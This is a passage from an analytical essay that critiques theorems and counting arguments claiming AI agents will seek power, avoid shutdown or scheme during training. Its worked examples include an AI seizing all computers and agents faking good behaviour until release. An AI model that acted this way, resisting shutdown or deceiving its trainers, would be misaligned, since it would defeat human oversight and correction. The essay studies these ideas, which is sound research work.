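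This conjecture goes beyond Turner's theorems, and simplicity alone isn't enough to support it. "Leave the dial alone" and "switch yourself off at once" are also simple goals, but neither gives an agent much reason to gain power. It matters more that the goal lets the agent keep benefiting over time and that the same means help it do so repeatedly. Many human goals, such as staying healthy or running a business, have both features, but an observer who assumes that an agent's goal has them is no longer ignorant of what the agent wants.

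### Dreamland

Counting outcomes can also mislead when it separates outcomes that hardly differ. Suppose the first prize in Take or Wait is a mug that comes in 20 colours, and Sia can choose the colour. If we treat each colour as a separate outcome with its own independent utility, 20 of her 24 plans take the first prize, so she takes it five times in six, up from one time in five. If she doesn't care about colours, she still waits four times in five.

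Thorstad uses this effect against the theorems of Turner and colleagues. His *Dreamland Problem* replaces their single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Thorstad argues that the theorems then favour entering Dreamland.

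When the cleaning robot at the fork could end up in the dock, the kitchen or the garden, going left to the dock was best for a third of the ways to distribute three different rewards. Replacing the dock with eight sheep-counting states, in which the robot looks just as inactive from the outside, reverses the count. If the robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, and its ten possible final states all have different rewards, going left is best for four fifths of the arrangements.

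Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could make them harmless by teaching them about it, so the danger that the theorems were meant to reveal has an easy solution. If instead a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, and would value them similarly, we can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states, as the original argument that agents avoid shutdown did. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second view.

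A defender could reply that adding states to an agent's environment doesn't give it new desires. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. But it also counts against using the original theorems to predict what a particular agent will do, since the agent's attitude to shutdown doesn't depend on how many other states exist either.

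Another reply is to count only differences that the agent's goals might plausibly depend on. Many goals depend on how kitchens and gardens differ, such as in their temperature, their contents and who visits them, but few depend on whether a machine has counted 411 sheep or 412. This seems the most natural way to restore the original conclusion, and it resembles Turner's appeal to simple goals. However, it requires an assumption about goals that symmetry alone doesn't justify, because an observer who knew nothing about the robot's goals couldn't rule out that they depend on the exact count.

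A defender could also avoid counting states by asking whether the states reachable through one choice include all those reachable through the other. If an agent that stays outside Dreamland today can still enter tomorrow, it can end up in any state it could have reached by entering today, as well as others. Adding more sheep to Dreamland then adds the same options to both choices. For an agent that doesn't mind the delay, staying outside is at least as good however finely we divide the states.

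This reply doesn't apply to Thorstad's own example, in which the agent can enter Dreamland only at the start. It fits ordinary shutdown better, since a machine that keeps running today can usually be switched off later. But it doesn't cover a machine that cares about doing as people ask, because for that machine shutting down a day late is a different outcome from shutting down when asked.

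## Is it reasonable to treat an agent's goals as drawn at random?

A machine that cares about doing as people ask may accept shutdown even if most rearrangements of its goals would make it resist. Whether such machines are rare depends on how machines get their goals, and most theorems about power don't model that process. They assume a distribution of goals that treats all outcomes alike, so the accuracy of their predictions about real agents depends on how well that assumption fits.

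### Possible goals and likely goals

One reason to consider a very wide range of goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. As Tarsney explains, engineers can train a system to be very good at finding means to ends, but this doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power for its own sake.

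If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then want it. But we can't infer from it how common each goal will be. Similarly, a newborn can learn any human language, but one born in Lisbon to Portuguese parents will almost certainly learn Portuguese. Giving each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages an equal chance would make that outcome seem very unlikely.

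Tarsney needs only the weaker claim about what is possible. He combines this with the claim that it is hard to give a machine the values we want, or at least hard to be sure we have succeeded. If agents tend to seek power by default, he argues, nobody should be extremely confident before a machine's release that training has removed that tendency. His argument requires bad goals to have more than a tiny probability, but not to be as likely as good ones. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to remove such tendencies.

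### The principle of indifference

To get from "possible" to "equally likely", we need something like the *principle of indifference*: if we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, we should give them equal probabilities. This works well for a die. To show how it goes wrong, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If we know nothing else about the cubes, how likely is it that the next one has sides of at most 1 centimetre?

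| What we treat as evenly spread | Possible values | Values for a side of at most 1 cm | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer one row to another.

Tarsney avoids part of this difficulty because he doesn't assume that utilities are evenly spread. If we squared every utility in any goal distribution he allows, the result would still meet his conditions, so his theorems would still apply. But the difficulty affects exact figures, such as the 50.3 per cent chance that a random agent chooses the offer with the mystery ticket. His symmetry condition also depends on which outcomes we list, as we saw with the sheep in Dreamland.

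*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the principle of indifference altogether. It argues that the principle works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. A falling die can turn to any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, so spreading probability evenly over the angles would give the wrong answer.

They also discuss a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to the quantity that explains the others. If workers set the factory's machine to a certain length, the length explains the volume, so we should spread our probabilities evenly over lengths and answer 1/2. An agent's goals also have causes, which for a trained machine include the training data, the rewards, the network's design and its random initial settings. On Huemer's view, we should therefore start with our uncertainty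 about these causes and work out which goals they would produce, which is much harder than counting goals.

### What an agent would do with other values

Thorstad objects that agents act on their own values, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, each with an entrance and two further places. Each number is how much the agent values a place, with the entrance listed first.

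| Values | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | What the agent favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | 3 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | shutting down |
| After one swap | 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | going right |
| After a different swap | 2 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | going left |

Thorstad grants that most rearrangements of this agent's values would make it avoid shutdown. But that supports a prediction only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. If slightly different training would have produced them, engineers who train many such agents should expect many to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of Turner and colleagues, but he doubts that rearranged values would arise so easily.

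He compares the agent to himself when he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but he doesn't think he came close to having such values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is best in only a quarter of the ways to assign the four values to the four options, down from half when there were two. But adding these options doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

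The analogy is convincing for the kinds of choices his upbringing prepared him for, but less so for unfamiliar ones. Someone's kindness to old ladies is a much weaker guide to how he would behave as head of the secret police. Thorstad also assumes that the machine is fairly good at learning values and that its training is reasonably well chosen, assumptions that people who worry about power-seeking often dispute.

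In his 2024 paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad makes a related complaint, which he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, so they show at most that designers should use some judgement. Showing that good judgement will be difficult or will often fail takes a separate argument.

### The observer's ignorance

The best reply to Thorstad is Tarsney's view that the goal distribution describes an observer's ignorance, not how agents get their goals. For example, the friend who buys Nora's rail pass doesn't think that Nora's tastes were chosen at random.

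This reply is correct, but it applies only to an observer who is ignorant. If the friend knew that Nora burns easily and hates sand, she shouldn't treat the coast like any other destination. Similarly, the people who train a machine know what data and rewards they used, and they have seen how the machine behaves. They could start with a symmetric distribution, but they would have to revise it in light of this evidence.

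How much the starting point matters depends on how well the evidence can distinguish between the possibilities. Suppose an observer begins with odds of nine to one that a machine would resist shutdown in a real emergency, then watches it accept shutdown in 20 tests. If a machine that would resist in an emergency had only an even chance of accepting in each test, independently of the others, the odds of resistance would fall below one in 100,000. The observer could have started with very different odds and still concluded that resistance was unlikely. But if such a machine would accept shutdown in every test, the odds would stay at nine to one.

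Carlsmith gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. An agent that understands its situation may behave well during training because doing so leads to its release and gives it more power in the world. An agent could have this reason under many goals, whereas few goals include behaving well for its own sake. Training that rewards good behaviour may therefore produce agents that behave well only as a means to something else.

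Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that such an agent would earn high rewards for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that these rewards would strengthen the goals behind its performance. They expect it to seek power more directly after its release. If they are right, treating goals as random understates the danger, because training favours goals that lead to power-seeking.

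Neither argument is independent evidence that power is useful for most goals, since both assume that the agent already sees a use for power. Carlsmith's argument also treats a kind of goal as more likely because there are many goals of that kind. That inference requires some reason to think that training doesn't strongly favour the few other goals.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorems. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals, so we can't treat those goals as drawn at random from all possible goals. They also accept Turner's 2022 point that an agent may not learn to pursue the reward its trainers used.

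They therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which a program earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level both fit everything the program did in training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

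Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent finds itself in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof pairs up goals in much the same way as Turner and Tadepalli's:

1. Take any compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some new place that the agent can keep returning to. Since the agent saw neither in training, the swapped goal fits the training just as well.
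3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other reward again and again. If it is patient enough, the swapped goal makes it avoid shutdown.
4. With *n* such places, each goal that favours shutdown gives rise to *n* goals that favour carrying on, and no two swaps produce the same goal.

So, ignoring ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine places to return to, this is at least 90 per cent. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal probability, and conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

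Step 2 seems to need an assumption they don't state. Suppose the agent could have reached the garden in training but never went there. If a swap moves a large reward to the garden, staying away becomes a mistake, and the new goal no longer fits the training. The proof works if the agent couldn't have reached either of the swapped places from anywhere it went in training.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative. In the cleaning robot example, the dock is one step away, the kitchen and the garden are two steps away, the hall has no reward, and the discount rate is 0.9. In this version the robot collects the dock's reward only once, but if it goes to the kitchen or the garden it stays there and collects the reward at every step, so that reward counts 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9 times. If the three places have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in any order, the robot never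 goes to the dock, because the dock is worth at most 3 and the better of the other two is worth at least 18. If the rewards are −3, −2 and −1, the robot always goes to the dock, where it loses at most 3 instead of at least 9. Engineers often use negative rewards, for example by subtracting a little at every step to make an agent hurry.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, has finitely many states and actions, and cares enough about the future. They also assume that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

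The most doubtful assumption is that every goal compatible with the agent's behaviour in training is equally likely. That behaviour doesn't limit the rewards for places the agent could never have reached, so choosing a goal at random makes the agent's values there unrelated to everything it learned. If a robot has gone to its dock when asked in a thousand different kitchens, this assumption implies that we can't use its record to predict what it will do in a building it has never seen.

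### Counting arguments

Krakovna and Kramar's result is an example of a *counting argument*. The online post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, someone might argue that superintelligent machines will probably want to kill us because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with our survival.

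Belrose and Pope criticize a counting argument from a later report by Carlsmith about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power and pursue its own. According to this argument, a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are "more" possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

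They reply with a parody. A neural network must learn a fairly specific rule to answer questions it hasn't seen, while one that merely memorises its training examples can give any answers to other questions. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one of them.

This conclusion is false, as Belrose and Pope show with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of different rules that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all these rules are useless for the remaining problems. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that fail to generalise, by rewarding them for doing badly on new examples. These were often very similar to the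 networks that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training seems to avoid them.

In comments on the essay, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended corrected versions of the argument. One correction is to count the network settings or programs that produce each behaviour, instead of counting the behaviours themselves. Suppose every program is ten bits long. A simple rule might depend on only three bits, leaving seven free, so 128 programs follow it. An irregular rule that depends on nine bits leaves one free, so only two programs follow it. Even if there are 30 irregular rules for every simple one, a program picked at random is about twice as likely to follow a simple rule as an irregular one. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

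The corrected argument can still predict bad goals if they are simple or very numerous, but the prediction now depends in large part on how simple they are. As one commenter pointed out, we can work out our chance of winning a lottery by counting tickets only because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible guesses about its chance of landing heads are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 60 per cent.

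Another commenter replied that the parody applies only to systems that don't know they are in training. A schemer clever enough to understand its situation would give the right answers whatever it wanted, so its behaviour would not reveal its goal, just as the observer learns nothing from 20 shutdown tests. The commenter accepted that programs like those that play CoinRun are nowhere near this capable, and that counting goals would be negligible evidence if such scheming were unlikely for other reasons.

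Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a separate goal that could change while its ability to plan stays the same. The theorems about power depend on something like this separation, because they rearrange an agent's rewards and assume that the agent would pursue the new ones equally well. Belrose and Pope argue that building such a general planner takes a lot of resources, and that training a whole network for its particular tasks usually works better. They think that saying a system has a goal only describes a pattern in its behaviour.

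Some current systems do accept new goals easily. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words and a language model makes a plan and carries it out. These agents come closer to having a place where someone can insert a goal. But the user chooses the goal, so being able to insert one is no reason to think it is random.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody shows that counting behaviours is a bad way to predict the results of training, but refuting this argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also offer other reasons, for example that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly in response to subtle signs that it could escape.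 These reasons are more relevant because they concern what training favours, but Belrose and Pope develop them too briefly to justify so low a figure.

Turner has accepted much of this criticism. In 2024 he described his two main papers on power as irrelevant counting arguments and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours of his own work. He also told Ngo that he still thought the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan using their own utility functions. That leaves open whether training produces such agents and which utility functions they would have.

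### Evidence from trained systems

If counting possible goals isn't a way to work out which ones agents will have, we need evidence about how agents get their goals. Thorstad thinks we can't predict an agent's behaviour from claims about "most" value functions without assumptions about how it learns and where it trains. He reads Gallow's theorems as support for this view, since they suggest that we can't show agents will seek power in a problematic sense without assuming more about what they want.

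Thorstad's own evidence is slight. He asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every human with tumours to speed up the research. The reply was no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm.

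GPT-4o could evidently recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, which counts against the idea that an advanced system would read its instructions as crudely as the machines in some thought experiments. But the exchange was short, and a model may not do what it says it would. Thorstad described the model as far from the best, and developers have since released much more capable ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith imagines agents trained to get bananas. They might come to understand very well what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever people give them bananas for it, while still caring only about bananas.

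Experiments with game-playing programs tell us more about how goals form, because researchers can see what a program does when conditions change. In Langosco and colleagues' 2022 CoinRun experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the end. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem.

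An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, but the program learned to go for the coin. This is evidence against treating all compatible goals as equally likely. But the fix was easy because the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. To fix shutdown behavior the same way, trainers would have to know which features of a real shutdown request their tests lacked. Even then, a machine that could tell a real request from a test might behave differently when the request was real.

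Thorstad describes two similar failures. A program that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, and in new surroundings it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest. He argues that both programs were very simple, and that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that people have written about, but a system could understand why collecting keys for their own sake is a mistake and still have that goal.

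In this small example, the program came to treat collecting keys as an end rather than a means. It kept collecting them after it had more than it could use, which wasn't a sensible way to open chests in that setting. An observer who saw only the growing pile might have thought the program was gathering resources for some further goal. These experiments are therefore better evidence about which goals training produces than about whether seeking power would be a rational way to achieve them.

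## When does the usefulness of power make it rational to pursue it?

The program that kept collecting keys it couldn't use was treating a means as an end. An agent that wants power only as a means has to consider whether getting it is worth the trouble. Trying to become a billionaire isn't worth the trouble for Gallow. In another of his examples, the superintelligent agent Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving her own mind, inventing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational.

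Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for us. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. This is only partly convincing. Whether an agent minds deceiving a bank depends on its desires, but the time it needs to earn a million dollars and its chance of success depend largely on its abilities.

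### How good a chance an agent needs

Suppose an agent can either try to gain power or carry on as it is. Let *h* be its expected utility if it tries and succeeds, *f* its expected utility if it tries and fails, and *s* its expected utility if it doesn't try. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, trying is better than not trying when

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *s*

As long as success is better than failure, we can rearrange this as

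*p* > (*s* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

The right-hand side is the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, it equals *s*. An agent that can already expect 0.9 needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success, and one that can expect only 0.1 needs better than 10 per cent.

These two agents could be in the same situation but want different things. Suppose each faces ten equally likely outcomes and values an outcome at 1 if it likes it and 0 if it doesn't. The first agent likes nine of the outcomes, so its expected value is 0.9. The second likes only one, so its expected value is 0.1. Both have equally little control over what happens, but the second has much more reason to gamble.

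The threshold also depends on what failure would cost and how much success would bring:

| Agent's situation | *s* | *f* | *h* | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well off, loses everything if it fails | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | over 90% |
| Badly off, loses everything if it fails | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | over 10% |
| Well off, loses little if it fails | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | over 33% |
| Badly off, gains little if it succeeds | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | over 67% |

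The number *h* is the value of success after the agent has done whatever it takes to succeed, so it can be much lower than the value of receiving the same power as a gift. For Nora, a rail pass was worth 0.92 as a gift but only 0.6 if she had to queue for it, which is less than the 0.8 she could expect with her coast ticket.

According to the value claim, an agent would usually be better off with more power. Whether it is rational to pursue that power also depends on what the agent would have to give up to try, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

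### Goals that are soon satisfied

Someone who wants one stick of gum and is standing in the shop with a dollar has almost nothing to gain from a million dollars, because her *s* is already close to 1. If she would have to risk her dollar to get the million, she should refuse unless she is nearly certain to win.

She might still take steps that require little effort and carry little risk. Suppose she has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the gum, and a further precaution would make it certain if it worked. If failure would leave her with no chance, the precaution is worth trying only if it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of working. But if failure would only lower her chance to 99.8 per cent, the precaution is worth trying whenever it is more likely than not to work. This is why Bostrom's machine, whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, might keep checking them. A modest goal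 gives an agent a strong reason to avoid dangerous gambles, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop once its goal is very probably achieved.

Other goals can never be completed, and whether an agent with such a goal should gamble on seizing power depends on how much it values further progress. Suppose a machine's goal is to calculate digits of π. It expects to calculate a trillion with the computers it has, and a million times as many if it seizes every computer in the world. If it tries and fails, people will switch it off before it calculates any more. If each digit is worth as much to it as the last, it should try whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million. If it instead values each tenfold increase in the number of digits equally, so that a trillion digits are worth 12, a million trillion are worth 18, and being switched off at once is worth 0, it should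 try only if its chance is better than 12/18, or about 67 per cent.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that convergence is most useful for prediction when agents have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no position could be better for it. If trying and failing to get absolute power would bring the outcome it likes least, the chance of success it needs for the attempt to be rational depends only on how good its prospects are without trying.

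No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If gaining power would give it a 99 per cent chance of bringing about any outcome it chose, that power would be worth at least 0.99. If the agent could expect 0.5 without seeking power, and would get 0 if it tried and failed, it would need about a 50.5 per cent chance of success to make trying worthwhile, compared with 50 per cent for absolute power.

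Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power will tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they can already expect something very good or the attempt itself would be very bad by their own standards. But in a world like the present one, many agents compete, and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power is then usually risky, and it can rule out things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

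He most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it, but he leaves the calculation for later. We can work out a small case using the clerk who draws Nora's destination from a hat, giving the coast, the museum and home a one in three chance each. Suppose passengers can swap their place in the draw for a gamble that lets them choose their destination if they win and sends them to the place they like least if they lose.

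If a passenger values her favourite destination at 1, her least favourite at 0 and the remaining one at *m*, the draw is worth (1 + *m*)/3 to her. She is therefore indifferent when her chance of winning is also (1 + *m*)/3. For Nora, *m* is 0.6, so she needs a chance better than 53 per cent. Someone who cares only about reaching her favourite place (*m* = 0) needs better than 33 per cent, and someone who cares only about avoiding the worst (*m* = 1) needs better than 67 per cent.

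If passengers' utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, *m* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which gives the following figures:

| Chance of winning | Share of passengers who gamble |
| --- | --- |
| 33% or less | none |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 67% or more | all |

If there were many more destinations, with utilities of the same kind, nearly every passenger's threshold would be close to 50 per cent. A small increase in the chance of winning could then lead many cautious passengers to gamble.

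These figures apply to people with no control over where they go. Members of the railway club may adjust the odds in the draw, so as a member Nora could already expect 0.72. She would therefore gamble only if her chance of winning were above 72 per cent.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reaches a similar problem through the theory of reasons. Philosophers widely agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin thinks we shouldn't accept such an alarming premise on intuition alone, and asks what "promotes"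 means.

On the *probabilistic* account, an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving that goal above some baseline. It is hard to say what that baseline is. Sharadin illustrates the problem with Artie, who wants a job at Princeton.

- Suppose the baseline is Artie's chance if he does nothing. If the department will hire him unless he contacts them, doing nothing is how he gets the job. But doing nothing can't give him a better chance than doing nothing.
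- Suppose the baseline is his chance if he doesn't do the act in question. An email to the chair would get him the job, but if he didn't write to the chair he would write to the dean, which would work equally well. The email to the chair then doesn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees the job.
- Suppose the baseline is his chance just before he acts. Artie now wants tenure. He would have a 95 per cent chance if he published regularly, 75 per cent if he published now and then, and almost none if he never published. Because he will probably publish regularly, his chance starts at about 91 per cent. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75, so this would count as working against tenure.

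Sharadin accepts a solution he developed with Finnur Dellsén, which compares each act with a particular alternative. Occasional publishing promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

He then applies this to an imaginary man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. So he has an instrumental reason to choose people over poison, but this shouldn't worry his neighbours unless he often has to choose between the two.

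Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. Almost any agent would do better to seek extreme amounts than to seek none. But agents rarely face only those two options, and we could make the choice rarer still, for instance by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. Sharadin argues against the much more worrying claim that almost any agent would do better to seek extreme amounts than moderate ones. Someone who wants gum does equally well with moderate resources, and someone who wants to be middle class does worse with a fortune.

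This comparison fits the threshold calculation. If an agent has a single goal that it either achieves or doesn't, its expected utility is its probability of success, so trying for more power promotes the goal, compared with staying put, exactly when *p* is above the threshold. Decision theorists have always compared acts with their alternatives, so doing this explicitly doesn't refute anything Bostrom says about a particular choice. But it does rule out inferring that an option is better than anything else the agent could do just because it is better than having nothing.

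Defenders of convergence could reply that the gum and the middle-class life are poor examples, because people will want machines that cure diseases or raise profits, and these aims have no obvious end. Sharadin answers that Bostrom's argument was meant to cover almost any goal, so anyone who restricts it to open-ended goals has to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have them. He adds that even for an agent with an open-ended goal, extreme resources may be useful to have but not to pursue, because pursuing them is usually harder than pursuing moderate resources and can fail in worse ways.

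This last criticism of the inference is right, but it doesn't favour moderation in every case. A small company that tries to dominate its market may ruin itself, whereas a company that already has better products and more money than all its competitors runs a much smaller risk. How far an agent should go depends on its chances of success at each level of ambition, and we can't infer these from its goal being open-ended.

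On the *fit-based* account, which doesn't use probabilities, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Someone who wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes that goal each time she counts another grain. Supporters like this account because it covers goals that nobody can achieve. Someone who wants to achieve nothing can't succeed, since success would be an achievement, but she gets closer by ruining her other projects.

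Sharadin points out that owning more resources doesn't in itself make the world more like one with a fully counted beach. On the fit-based account, acquiring extreme resources therefore promotes a goal only if those resources are part of the goal. This seems to rule out too much, because buying a notebook to record the count wouldn't promote the goal either. Sharadin allows for this by noting that supporters of the account usually add a condition about probability, which brings back the need to compare each act with an alternative.

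Sharadin concludes that whether agents have reason to seek dangerous amounts of resources depends on what they want, and that neither account supports Bostrom's general premise. His argument concerns only whether such reasons exist. He thinks that even if they do, they are probably very weak, but he leaves the question of their strength to a separate paper.

### Other goals, constraints and aversions

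An agent with several goals has to consider how trying to gain power would affect all of them, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates.

Suppose a mayor wants a new library and a fair election. If she runs an honest campaign, she has a 50 per cent chance of winning and getting the library built. If she rigs the vote, she has a 90 per cent chance, but the election won't be fair. If the library is worth 0.3 to her and a fair election 0.7, an honest campaign is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85. Rigging is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and would be worth only 0.3 if it were certain to work. If the library is worth 0.9 to her and a fair election only 0.1, an honest campaign is worth 0.55 and rigging 0.81, so rigging is the better option for her even though she still values fairness.

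Thorstad is right that one can't infer what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful for one of its goals. But he overstates what defenders of instrumental convergence have to prove when he says that artificial agents would have to be utterly unconcerned about the consequences. The agents would only have to care less about the harm than about what they could gain.

An agent with a strict constraint refuses to do certain things whatever the benefits. If a mayor would never rig an election, no matter how much good she could do in office, a better chance of winning wouldn't change her mind. An agent could also dislike holding power itself, as some people dislike being in charge of a committee.

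Tarsney suggests that, to an ignorant observer, an agent is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Suppose the agent's feelings about seeking power, apart from anything it would do with the power, are worth between −10 and 10 units of utility to it, with every value equally likely. If power would otherwise bring a net benefit of 1 unit, the agent seeks it whenever those feelings are worth more than −1, which has a probability of 55 per cent. If the costs and risks instead exceed the benefits by 1 unit, the probability that the agent seeks power is 45 per cent.

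The even balance of likes and dislikes therefore leaves only a weak bias, whose direction depends on whether the attempt to gain power was worthwhile to begin with. The balance also holds only for someone who knows nothing about the machine's preferences. Engineers who have trained a machine not to seek power have some reason to expect an aversion, although they may be wrong about how strong it is or when it applies.

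### Agents that don't maximise expected utility

The threshold formula assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Omohundro expected advanced agents to do this because others could exploit those that don't. Harris's summary of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* lists three claims that would together make AI systems predictable: that AI will avoid such exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

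The value claim mostly holds without the assumption. An agent doesn't need a precise attitude to risk to see that it loses nothing by accepting extra options it can ignore without penalty. The assumption matters much more when the agent has to risk something.

A cautious agent might treat a chance of success *p* as if it were only *p*², so that a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that can already expect 0.1 would need a chance of success above about 32 per cent before it gambled, and an agent that can expect 0.9 would need about 95 per cent. Without this caution, the thresholds would be 10 and 90 per cent. An even more cautious agent might judge each option only by its worst possible result, and would refuse any gamble that could leave it worse off. Another agent might accept any position worth at least 0.6 and have no interest in improving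 on it.

None of these agents maximises expected utility, yet all of them could plan well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more specific alternative, an agent designed to let people switch it off. Roughly, it ignores how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time, but otherwise maximises expected utility.

Suppose a machine makes 5 paperclips if people switch it off at noon and 20 if they let it run until evening, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It can raise the chance of running until evening to 90 per cent by giving up one paperclip.

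| | Switched off at noon | Runs until evening | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Gives up one paperclip | 4 | 19 | 17.5 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser gives up the paperclip because that raises its expected utility. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of time, and it does nothing because that leaves it with one more paperclip in each case.

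This kind of agent would have no reason to give anything up to survive, but it could still want other forms of power. For example, it would want a faster machine if that machine would make more paperclips both by noon and by evening. Dropping the usual assumption therefore weakens the pursuit claim for some kinds of power but not for others. How much this matters in practice depends on whether people can train such agents and whether the agents keep choosing this way.

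### Taking power from others

The friends in Tarsney's pizza example can't gain power by taking it from each other, because they all defer to one another. Suppose instead that two sisters, Ana and Bea, have inherited a house. Ana wants to sell it and Bea wants to live in it. If Ana can make sure they sell the house, Bea can't make sure they keep it.

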